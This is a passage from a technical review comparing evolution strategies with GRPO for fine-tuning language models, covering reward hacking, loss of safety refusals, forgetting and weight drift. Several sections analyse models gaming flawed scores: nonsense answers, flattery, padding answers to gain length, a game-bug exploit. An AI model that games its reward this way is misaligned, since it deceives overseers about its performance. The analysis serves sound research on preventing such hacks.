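| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
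| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of nonsensical symbols. Larger values of β prevented this. ES had no KL penalty, and Qiu and colleagues report no hacking in any of its runs. (A forum summary of the paper's first version, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, mentions "a couple of examples" under ES too.)

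The best ES setting scored 0.919 and the best GRPO setting 0.911, a difference of 16 characters, which is well within GRPO's variation between runs. ES reached its score with about half the KL divergence, but with four runs each, the difference in KL divergence is less than two standard errors. The results across many settings are more convincing, because ES models were closer to the base model than GRPO models at a given score, even when Qiu and colleagues varied GRPO's learning rate. This is somewhat surprising, since most of the movement under ES is random and can add KL divergence without raising the score.

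ES was also more consistent. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times higher, but they compare GRPO's most variable setting in the table with ES's least variable one. For the best setting of each method, the ratio is just under 5.

Leaving out the hacked runs makes the first two rows hard to interpret. GRPO without a penalty appears to stay closer to the base model than GRPO with β = 0.0167, although a penalty should keep the model closer. Apart from chance, the likely reason is that the excluded runs had moved furthest from the base model. Including them would probably raise GRPO's KL divergence, and perhaps its score.

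Qiu and colleagues do not say how many runs they excluded. Both GRPO rows have a standard deviation, so presumably at least two of the four runs remained in each, which would mean that two to four of the eight GRPO runs hacked. None of the eight ES runs in the table did. If hacking were equally likely under both methods, the probability that all the hacked runs would be GRPO runs is about 23% if two runs hacked and 4% if four did. Zero hacks in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%.

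A larger problem is that a hack can never outscore the intended behaviour in this task. The reference answer already earns the maximum, and a single random symbol can at best tie with "8", as can "7", which is wrong but not nonsensical. A model that shortens its answers while otherwise keeping the base model's preferences will arrive at "8" without losing any reward. The experiment therefore shows that ES kept to sensible answers when nonsense scored no better. Reward models and faulty verifiers are a harder test because they often score the hack higher than the intended behaviour.

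### What averaging over weights does

Qiu and colleagues base their premise about neighbourhoods on *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). A finite-difference method estimates the slope at one point by making tiny changes to the weights. ES with a larger σ raises the average score over a neighbourhood of weights, and Lehman and colleagues show that this can lead it to different weights than a finite-difference method would reach.

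The first experiments used landscapes with only two weights. In one, the score rises along a path that gets narrower. Finite differences followed the path to its end, while ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway, because further on too many of its samples fell off the sides. Stopping early would be an advantage if the end of the path were a hack, but ES would stop just as early if the end were a correct solution that needed precise weights.

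In another landscape, a hill has a small hole at its summit where the score is zero. ES with σ = 0.16 settled over the hole. Most of the cloud landed on the high ground around it, so the average score was high even though the central point scored zero. For language models, the central point is the model that people will use, so a high average over noisy copies doesn't guarantee that the model itself is good, even by the score it was trained on.

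Lehman and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, using a network with about 167,000 weights. They compared ES with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. They took ten networks from each method, all with similar scores, and tested each one under a thousand separate random perturbations of its weights (σ = 0.02). They then divided the median perturbed score by the original score. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

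This is good evidence that ES can find solutions that tolerate weight noise, although the test used the same noise scale as training. Lehman and colleagues did not study reward hacking, and they leave open whether robustness to weight noise has any other benefit. Qiu and colleagues cite this work as having shown that ES is less susceptible to reward hacking, which goes beyond its results.

One commenter on the forum summary argued that ES merely estimates the gradient of the expected reward, so it should lead to about as much reward hacking as any other method. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves a related result. It compares the ES estimate with one that first subtracts the unperturbed model's score from every member's score, and shows that the difference vanishes as the population grows. But this doesn't make ES equivalent to a method that takes tiny steps,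 because both estimates use the same noise of size σ, and with a large σ both follow the slope of the smoothed objective.

A policy gradient also maximises an average, over sampled outputs, so describing reinforcement learning as optimising a single solution is only half right. However, it puts no direct pressure on the model to keep the score high when the weights change.

It is also unclear how robust ES makes language models. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, almost every noisy copy was worse than the unperturbed model. Noise of σ = 0.001 is therefore large enough for the smoothing to matter, but the intended solutions that ES found were not in flat regions either. *ESSAM* also suggests that plain ES does not reliably find flat regions, since adding an explicit search for them improved results in mathematics.

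### A narrow peak and a broad one

A small calculation shows when averaging over noisy copies protects against a hack. Suppose the score near a solution has the shape of a Gaussian hill with height *h* and width *w*, and falls off in *k* directions of weight space. All other directions leave the score unchanged. After averaging over noise of scale σ, the height at the centre becomes

$$h\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{k/2}$$

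In this example, the hack has height 3 and width σ, and the intended solution has height 1 and width 10σ. The last column adds a hack as broad as the intended solution.

| Sensitive directions *k* | Narrow hack | Intended solution | Broad hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.74 |

The narrow hack still wins with three sensitive directions but loses with four. With 18, the minimum that Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku results suggested, it has almost disappeared. The broad hack keeps nearly all of its lead in every row.

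The result depends heavily on the ratio of *w* to σ. With four sensitive directions, widening the narrow hack from σ to 1.2σ raises its smoothed score to 1.04, again above the intended solution's. Halving the noise scale instead makes the hack twice as wide as the noise and raises its score to 1.92. With 18 directions, a hack of height 3 outscores the intended solution if its width is at least about 2.7σ, roughly a quarter of the intended solution's width. So ES can avoid hacks that are much more fragile than honest behaviour, but it may still favour moderately fragile ones.

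A pass/fail verifier limits how much higher a hack can score than the intended solution. If the model can honestly solve 60% of the problems and a hack passes all of them, the hack scores 1.67 times as high. If the hack's peak has width σ, two sensitive directions would be enough to bring its averaged score below that of the intended solution. With the intended solution's height set to 1, the averaged scores would be 0.83 for the hack and 0.99 for the intended solution. Learned reward models usually have no such ceiling, so averaging may offer less protection with them.

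These heights show which peak is better under the smoothed objective, but ES follows the slope from where it starts and may never compare the two. Smoothing also widens a peak as it lowers it. With one sensitive direction, the slope towards the narrow hack from a distance of 3σ is more than three times as steep after smoothing as before. ES could therefore detect a narrow hack from further away than a method that measures only the local slope.

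### Which hacks are narrow?

A forum commenter doubted that reward hacking is generally a more brittle strategy. Whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what the designers wanted, and the commenter saw no reason why the geometry of the weights should reflect that.

ES may even favour some hacks over correct solutions, because it averages scores over noisy copies of the model. Suppose weight noise has a 1% chance of changing any given token that matters. Then 99% of noisy copies would still give a one-symbol answer that fools the verifier, but only about 37% would reproduce a correct solution with 100 essential tokens. The model can sometimes recover from a changed token, so 37% is pessimistic, but the hack is still likely to have the higher average score. ES would then move towards the hack even if both earn the same score without noise.

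The following table gives reasoned guesses for several kinds of hack. None of the widths comes from a measurement.

| Hack | Likely width | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Broad | Many weight changes lengthen answers, and a little extra length can earn a little extra score |
| Flattery | Broad | It is a general tone that carries over from one prompt to the next |
| Formatting that the scorer favours | Probably broad | A few early tokens often settle the format of the whole answer |
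| A single symbol that fools a judge | Uncertain | Few tokens can go wrong, but the base model rarely starts an answer this way |
| A long string that must be exact | Narrow | One changed character can break it |
| An exploit with many precise steps | Narrow | Every step has to survive the noise |

The broad hacks on this list are the ordinary biases of learned reward models. In the ESSA experiment on helpfulness, ESSA added more length per point of reward than LoRA-GRPO did, so there is no sign there that population search avoids exploiting length.

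Other evidence supports the premise that hacks have low-scoring neighbours, at least in some cases. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit at sharp peaks of the proxy score, where a small change in the answer shifts the score a lot. If the true quality of an answer changes only gradually, such a jump must be an error in the scorer. Their method penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions.

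In one of their runs, a 0.5-billion-weight model was trained on school mathematics using scores from a 1.5-billion-weight judge that was given the correct answers. The model eventually learned to exploit the judge, and its true score collapsed while the length of the gradient rose. With the penalty, the model didn't exploit the judge and its true score was higher. The penalty also kept models from focusing too much on format under rule-based scores, which suggests that formatting hacks may be narrower than assumed in the table.

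Ackermann and colleagues' theory covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, so only the experiments support applying it to text. They also say they don't show whether their method avoids regions that are flat but wrong. Policies that produce long or flattering answers may well lie in such regions.

Their results also weaken the case for ES, because they obtained flatter solutions with policy gradients. Their penalty outperformed a KL penalty in several settings, including training on human preferences. If flatness is what protects against hacking, GRPO with this penalty is a fairer baseline for ES than plain GRPO.

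The premise would be easy to test. A commenter on the forum summary proposed measuring the reward around hacked solutions and plotting it against the size of the noise. An experimenter could take one hacked and one honest model with equal scores, add noise at five scales, and score 30 noisy copies of each model per scale on 200 prompts. This takes 60,000 scored answers in total, about as many as one conciseness run used. If the hacked model's score falls faster, the premise holds for that hack. The hacked model should come from GRPO, because any hack that ES finds has already scored well under noise.

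### Finding a hack in the first place

A policy can only exploit a flaw that turns up during training, which gives the premise about token sampling some force. Suppose the base model begins an answer with a useless symbol once in 10,000 samples. A GRPO run in the conciseness experiment sampled 60,000 answers, so the symbol would appear about six times even if training never made it more likely. A greedy ES member produces it only if the noise makes it the most probable first token.

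However, greedy decoding accounts for much of this protection, and weight noise may contribute little. Repeating the conciseness experiment with two changes would separate their effects: letting the ES members sample their tokens, and stopping GRPO from sampling tokens below, say, 1% probability, which would slightly bias its gradient. If GRPO then no longer produced nonsense, the advantage of ES on this task would come from avoiding rare tokens. But a useful behaviour that the base model rarely shows would be equally hard for ES to find.

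The premise makes no difference for common behaviours. If the base model already flatters the user in a third of its answers, both methods will sample flattering answers in the first iteration.

Another exchange under the forum summary concerned a population in which one noisy copy out of a thousand finds a hack worth 100 points while the rest earn 1. With z-scores, the size of the hack's reward doesn't matter, because a single high scorer in a population of 1,000 always gets a z-score of about 32. At the usual step size of σ/2, the model moves 1.6% of the way towards that copy, compared with 9% in a population of 30. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding the hack, 500 iterations with 30 members would produce about 15 such steps, all pointing towards the hack in the directions that matter for it. ES can therefore still move towards a rare hack, but slowly.

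Evolutionary methods have a long record of exploiting badly specified scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), also led by Lehman, collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers, and one of its four categories covers this problem. In a well-known case, an experimenter tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move, and got tall ones that fell over. The anecdotes cover many kinds of evolutionary algorithm, and the editors chose them for being surprising, so they can't show whether ES exploits flawed scores more or less often than reinforcement learning.

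In a closer case, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) trained networks with 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. They used a simple form of ES that tries 798 noisy copies of the network, keeps the best 50 and moves to their weighted average. In one of three long runs on the game Qbert, ES found a bug that gave the network an average score of 263,242 points, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 in the other two runs. The exploit failed in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they began.

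So ES can find and keep a fragile hack, although fragility to a game's starting conditions differs from fragility to weight noise. The selection rule may also matter. If only the best 50 copies are kept, a hack can be selected even if it ruins most of the population, whereas Qiu and colleagues' version counts every copy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran the 2017 OpenAI version, which uses the whole population, and its three long runs on Qbert scored between 4,300 and 12,775. That fits the averaging argument, but one success in three runs against none in three is very weak evidence.

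### Ethical guardrails

Qiu and colleagues argue that because ES leads to less reward hacking, models fine-tuned with it are less likely to lose the base model's ethical guardrails, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests. They add that ES may make it easier to train models to behave ethically, since it is less likely to overfit to specific examples, and that it could reduce unintended misbehaviour in models fine-tuned by non-experts. They report no safety tests to support these claims.

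Even if ES does lead to less reward hacking, models could still lose their guardrails, because this can happen without any flaw in the score. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes safety degrading during fine-tuning even on benign data. A model trained on mathematics with a perfect verifier could become better at mathematics and worse at refusing harmful requests without any reward hacking.

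Averaging over noisy copies protects only the behaviour that the score measures. If the prompts are all arithmetic problems, a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests can score as well as one that still does. The random part of the ES update may then weaken refusals without affecting the score. Qiu and colleagues measured the low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment on eight harmless questions, so it is weak evidence that refusals are preserved.

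ES could protect refusals if the trainer added harmful requests to every batch and gave credit for declining them. ES would then favour weights whose noisy copies also refuse, and later fine-tuning might have more difficulty removing those refusals. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES solutions in general have this resilience, but the reasoning applies only to behaviour that the trainer scored.

Qiu and colleagues say that ES lowers the barrier to fine-tuning for non-experts because the experimenter only has to assign a score. This could also make reward hacking more common. People with little experience are more likely to write a flawed score, and if it rewards a broad hack such as flattery, ES may exploit it as readily as GRPO would.

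A proper test would measure refusals before and after training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) did this for two "self-evolution" algorithms, EVOL-RL and Abs-Zero, which are not evolution strategies in the sense used here. Models from three families initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and were 70% to 75% after 500.

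The same measurement could also compare ES and GRPO. An experimenter would train a copy of the same base model with each method on an ordinary task, stop both at the same task score, and give both models 500 harmful requests. With a starting refusal rate of 97%, the standard error is below one percentage point, so a drop as large as the one in the self-evolution runs would be clear. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

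## How far the model moves and what it forgets

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that the training score doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers call a severe loss of such abilities catastrophic forgetting. Two studies from 2026 report more of it with ES than with GRPO. This seems to contradict the conciseness experiment, where ES models had a low KL divergence from the base model. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from confusing three measures of how much a model changes.

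### Three measures of change

Weight change is the straight-line distance between the trained and base model's weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. On-task KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has shifted on prompts like those in training. Off-task change is the shift on other kinds of prompts, measured as a KL divergence or a difference in accuracy. Forgetting is a loss of off-task accuracy.

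A standard approximation connects weight change to KL divergence. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write it for a small weight change δ and a prompt *x* as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta+\delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \mathcal{I}_x(\theta)\,\delta$$

The Fisher information matrix I_x describes how strongly a step in each direction of weight space changes the output probabilities for that prompt. A step of length 0.1 in a direction with sensitivity 100 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. A step of length 10 in a direction with sensitivity 0.0001 gives 0.005 nats, so a step a hundred times as long can change the outputs much less. Because I_x differs between prompts, the same step can also change answers about chemistry without changing arithmetic answers.

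KL divergence doesn't show whether a change makes a model worse. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model with ES on mathematics, its output distribution on chemistry questions shifted by a median of 0.31 nats over three seeds. Its chemistry accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.5%, although it had not yet trained on chemistry.

### What the model lost

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tested each checkpoint on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable throughout.

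The evidence comes from one model, one training task and one test of older abilities, as Abdi and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the end of a run with its best checkpoint also overstates the decline a little, because the best checkpoint's score is partly luck. The continued fall in older abilities after Countdown scores had levelled off is harder to dismiss, and it means the extra training damaged those abilities without improving the new task.

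Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, using 100 ES iterations for each, and switched off GRPO's KL penalty so that it could not account for any difference. They used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, to test general knowledge and IFEval to test instruction following.

| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
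| After Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| After mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| After chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| After BoolQ | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

On MMLU, the ES model lost 3.7 points and the GRPO model gained 0.8. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so its standard error is about 0.4 points, much smaller than the ES model's loss. The two methods had the same MMLU accuracy after the first task, and the gap appeared only as ES training continued. On IFEval, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3, but both changes could be due to chance because IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points.

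ES also damaged what the model had just learned. With ES, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% straight after Countdown training to an average of 64.9% after training on the other three tasks, although the final figure varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 8.8 points). With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

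### Low KL on the task, higher KL elsewhere

The KL measurements from the same experiment explain how ES can appear both to preserve the model and to damage it. The table gives the median KL shift in nats over three seeds, after training on Countdown alone.

| Test prompts | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.200 | 0.381 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Chemistry | 0.137 | 0.012 |
| BoolQ | 0.135 | 0.051 |

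ES changed the model's behaviour on Countdown about half as much as GRPO did (0.21 nats against 0.38, averaged over seeds), but it changed behaviour on the other three tasks more than GRPO did. The conciseness experiment measured KL divergence only on short questions like those the models had trained to answer briefly, so its result should be compared with the Countdown result. The two agree, but neither low figure is evidence about the other three tasks.

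The evidence for greater off-task drift under ES is weaker than that table suggests. Hoy and colleagues divided each run's off-task KL by its on-task KL over all four stages. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 over three seeds, so the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Single runs could drift far off-task under either method. In one GRPO run, training on chemistry shifted the answers to BoolQ by 4.4 nats, compared with a median of 0.04.

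### A random walk in the weights

ES clearly moves the weights further than GRPO does. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the ES model was 87.3 units from the base model after training on Countdown, and the GRPO model was 1.0 unit away. Almost all of the ES distance follows from the update rule, regardless of what the model learned.

As the arithmetic on rounding showed, one iteration typically changes a weight by α/√N, because the squares of the z-scores always sum to N. If the weight has no effect on the score, its noise is independent of the z-scores, so the change has mean zero and a variance of α²/N. The next iteration draws fresh noise, so its change is independent of the last one and the variances add up. After T iterations the variance is α²T/N. If nearly all of the *d* weights behave like this, the expected squared distance from the base model is

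$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,d\,T}{N}$$

The model drifts in a random walk. The model would drift just as far if coin flips replaced the verifier's scores, because z-scoring gives random scores the same weight as informative ones.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion weights. The formula has no fitted constants, and for 100 iterations it gives a squared distance of 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100/30 = 7,500, so the distance should be 86.6.

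| Tasks finished | ES iterations | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

In longer runs of 500 iterations on a single task, the squared distance grew almost exactly linearly. The growth was 3.6% slower than predicted for Qwen3-4B and 2.4% faster than predicted for Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps.

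How much farther ES moves the model than GRPO does also depends on GRPO's settings. Abdi and colleagues found that ES moved it about a thousand times as far after 500 iterations, Hoy and colleagues found 87 to 107 times, and Ba and colleagues found 41 to 44 times. A small GRPO learning rate makes the ratio large whatever the ES settings.

### Dense and sparse updates

ES training changes nearly every weight. In Hoy and colleagues' models, only 3.8% of the weights had moved by less than 0.00001 after ES training on Countdown, compared with 88.0% after GRPO. The ES changes were also spread over more directions. Stable rank, which measures the effective number of directions in a matrix change, was about 1,100 for a typical weight matrix under ES and 60 under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that about 95% of weights hardly changed under GRPO, and they attribute the forgetting under ES to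 its large, dense updates.

Some of GRPO's sparsity may come from rounding. A distance of 1.0 spread over 4 billion weights means a typical change of about 0.000016 per weight. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012. If the saved models used that format, most weights would appear unchanged.

Rounding could also explain a finding about normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Ba and colleagues found ES's largest changes mostly in the weights of these layers and of attention layers, and they suggest that ES adapts the model through them. But normalisation weights are often near 1, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00390625 or 0.0078125 apart, so any change to such a weight is either zero or comparatively large. The largest changes that Ba and colleagues report, 0.01171875 and 0.015625, are exact multiples of the smaller spacing,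 as rounding would produce. Abdi and colleagues found that normalisation layers had the largest share of unchanged weights under ES, which is consistent with small changes being rounded to zero.

### A straight line between distant models

Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25, 50 and 75%, and tested the mixtures on all four tasks. Accuracy stayed close to or above a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies, although mixtures of models this far apart could easily have been useless.

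Their explanation is that the two models differ almost entirely in directions that have little effect on the task scores. Suppose a score depends on a weight *a* but not on a weight *b*. GRPO ends at *a* = 1, *b* = 0, while ES ends at *a* = 1, *b* = 87 because its random walk has moved *b*. Every mixture of the two models then has *a* = 1 and the same score.

If ES had made exactly GRPO's change and added random movement on top, the cosine of the angle between the two weight changes would be 1.0/87.3, or 0.011. Hoy and colleagues measured 0.0001 in real models, so ES moved less than 1% as far as GRPO did along GRPO's direction. Unless much of GRPO's movement was also unnecessary, ES must have reached its accuracy mostly through changes in other directions.

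The two methods can reach connected solutions by different routes. If the score near the base model forms a single broad hill that never curves upwards in any direction, then the score anywhere on a straight line between two points on the hill is at least the weighted average of the scores at the two ends. Some of the mixtures scored higher than this average. Both methods appear to have stayed on one such hill.

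### Why the task score gives no warning

Moving the weights in a direction that doesn't change the Countdown score can still change the HellaSwag score. As with refusals, a member can lose an ability that the training prompts don't test without scoring any lower, so the training score does nothing to restore that ability.

The cost of this can be estimated if accuracy on some other task falls off as a quadratic around the base model. Let *c* be the sum of its curvatures over all weights. Noise with variance *v* on every weight lowers the accuracy by *cv*/2 on average, so the random walk lowers it by

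$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2\,T}{N}$$

This loss grows in proportion to the number of iterations, whether or not the trained task is still improving. Abdi and colleagues' experiment shows this pattern, and MMLU also declines roughly steadily over four tasks. A KL penalty computed only on the trained task would not stop the loss, because it uses the same prompts as the score.

When α is half of σ, as in these runs, the expected loss is T/(4N) times the loss from adding one member's noise to the base model. For 500 iterations with 30 members, that is about four times. A trainer could therefore estimate the damage before training by adding noise with a standard deviation of α√(T/N) to the base model and running the off-task tests. For Abdi and colleagues' run, that standard deviation is 0.0020 per weight. If this noise alone lowered HellaSwag accuracy about as much as training did, the random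 walk would be enough to explain the drop.

Hoy and colleagues pushed a trained model further along different directions and measured its accuracy on MMLU and IFEval. Moving along the ES direction lowered accuracy about as much as moving in a random direction. Per unit of distance, moving along GRPO's direction lowered it more than either, but GRPO does less harm in training because it moves the model only a short distance.

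### A case where little was forgotten

Ba and colleagues dispute that large movement implies forgetting. They trained three models with ES and GRPO for two passes through the GSM8K training set and tested them on five other tasks, including commonsense questions, graduate-level science and programming. The next table, calculated from their results, shows the average change from the base model in percentage points. In the last two columns, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 sampled answers is right.

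| Model | ES, one answer | GRPO, one answer | ES, 32 answers | GRPO, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

These results show no sign of broad forgetting under ES, although the ES models moved more than 40 times as far as the GRPO models. The last column does show a loss for GRPO. Ba and colleagues tracked one model during training and found that GRPO made its token choices much more predictable, while ES hardly changed their predictability. A GRPO-trained model can therefore become more accurate on a single attempt but lose solutions that the base model would have found within 32 attempts.

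They conclude that overfitting to a small training set explains the earlier reports of forgetting better than weight change does. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 problems per task, as did Hoy and colleagues. But Hoy and colleagues saw no overfitting in their single-task runs with the same settings, so overfitting can't easily explain why MMLU declined.

The two studies may also disagree because ES probably moved the weights less in Ba and colleagues' run than in Abdi and colleagues', although it moved them a long way compared with GRPO in both. In Ba and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B model, 21% of the weights that changed at all moved by more than 0.001, 7.5% by more than 0.0015 and 2.4% by more than 0.002, which is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008. Abdi and colleagues trained the same model for 500 iterations, for which the random-walk formula gives a change of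 0.0020 per weight. The expected damage grows with the square of the change per weight, so Ba and colleagues' run should have done only about a sixth as much.

Training a model on coin-flip scores for 500 iterations would separate the two explanations. The model can't overfit to random scores, but it drifts as far as one trained with a real verifier. If its HellaSwag accuracy falls as it did in Abdi and colleagues' run, drift is enough to cause the forgetting.

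Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in the abstract of *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, which Cognizant also published under the title *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*. They describe the loss as performance drift, because accuracy on earlier tasks often recovers during ES training, and add that reinforcement learning can cause the same drift. The random walk alone does not easily explain this recovery, since a walk in billions of directions almost never retraces its steps. Accuracy could recover if much of the loss comes from a few behaviours, such as the format of answers, that later updates happen to restore. Small test sets can also make accuracy appear to recover.

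### Fewer iterations, smaller steps or more members

The formula α²dT/N suggests several ways to limit drift, but each also affects learning. When the score rises linearly with the weights, the useful movement after T iterations is α√s × T, where *s* is the share of the variation in members' scores that the slope explains. The table gives the values of both formulas for Hoy and colleagues' settings, with 200 prompts per iteration.

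| Setting | Scored answers | Useful movement | Random distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 30, T = 100, α = 0.00075 | 600,000 | 1 | 86.6 |
| Half the iterations | 300,000 | 0.5 | 61.2 |
| Half the step size | 600,000 | 0.5 | 43.3 |
| Half the step size, twice the iterations | 1,200,000 | 1 | 61.2 |
| Twice the members | 1,200,000 | 1 | 61.2 |
| Four times the members | 2,400,000 | 1 | 43.3 |

For a fixed amount of useful movement *U*, substituting α = U/(T√s) gives a squared distance of

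$$\frac{d\,U^2}{s\,N\,T}$$

The random distance depends on N and T only through their product NT, the total number of members evaluated. Halving it takes four times as many evaluations, whether they come from larger populations or from more iterations with smaller steps. Smaller steps make rounding losses worse, so they need the 32-bit master copy of the weights more than larger populations do. Raising *s*, for example by giving all members the same prompts, also reduces drift.

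Stopping early is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks once performance on the task has levelled off. Abdi and colleagues' model had made nearly all its gains on Countdown by iteration 200, when the expected squared drift was 40% of its value at iteration 500. In Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment, 300 iterations per task caused marked losses on earlier tasks and 100 caused far fewer, but the shorter runs also lowered single-task accuracy, most of all in chemistry.

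Choosing the population size by training score alone tends to give too small a population. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 on GSM8K and found that 16 was nearly as good as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. But with the same step size, a population of 16 drifts twice as far as one of 64. In their half-billion-weight model, the drift with 8 members was apparently large enough to harm even the trained task, as reward fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300. With 64 members, reward rose from 0.509 to 0.529 over the same period.

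### Pulling the weights back

Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, which would itself take the model away from the base model. Schweighofer and colleagues propose Anchored Weight Decay, which pulls towards the base model's weights θ₀ instead. Cognizant (2026) calls it a minimal change to the ES update rule. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, give the rule as

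$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

where ĝ_t is the usual weighted average of the noise and λ sets the strength of the pull. In a direction that doesn't affect the score, each iteration multiplies the accumulated drift by 1 − αλ before adding new noise. The variance per weight then stops growing and settles at

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^2}\approx\frac{\alpha}{2\lambda N}$$

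With λ = 10 and the Countdown step size of 0.0005, this variance equals that of an unanchored random walk after 100 iterations, however long training continues. After 500 iterations, the distance due to random movement would be 45% of what it would be without the anchor.

The anchor also reduces useful movement. On a score that rises linearly, the same settings would leave 72% of the random distance and 70% of the useful movement after 150 iterations, so the anchor acts much like a smaller step size. Its advantage appears once the task has levelled off, when the score's slope keeps the useful weights near their new values and the anchor stops the other weights from drifting.

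Latif and colleagues tested the anchor while using ES to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Two runs used the same 30 training prompts and differed only in λ, which was 10 or 0. They checked for forgetting by testing the model on 200 mathematics problems.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics |
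|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ES without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ES with the anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |

The anchored model solved only two more mathematics problems than the unanchored one, too few to show that the anchor preserved anything. The anchor had a clearer benefit on the trained goal, lowering the rate of unsafe responses by a further 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). Each model was trained only once, so the interval reflects the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Both checkpoints came from iteration 150, before the anchor's main advantage should appear.

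A trainer can also reduce the drift after training. Ba and colleagues set all changes smaller than a threshold to zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a threshold of 0.0015 undid 92% of the changes and removed 59% of the squared distance, and accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same. They infer that ES's gains come from a small subset of larger changes. But the larger changes may be the tail of the bell curve. If every weight's change is a large random part plus a tiny useful one, the biggest 8% of changes contain about 41% of the useful movement, which may have been enough for a 3-point gain on GSM8K.

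If so, shrinking every change would work better than discarding the small ones. Multiplying the weight change by 0.64 leaves the same squared distance as discarding the small changes, but keeps 64% of the useful movement. This takes one line of code, and a trainer can try several factors and test each result on the trained task and on other tasks.

### Searching fewer directions or scoring more abilities

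Restricting the search reduces *d*. ESSA adjusts only a few thousand singular values, so it can't drift in billions of directions, and in the helpfulness experiment its adapter changed less than LoRA-GRPO's. We can't calculate from the formula how much forgetting this prevents, because changing one singular value alters a whole matrix and may affect other abilities far more than changing one weight would. EGGROLL's low-rank noise should not reduce *d*, because its updates add up to full-rank changes and each entry of the noise has the same variance as in ordinary ES.

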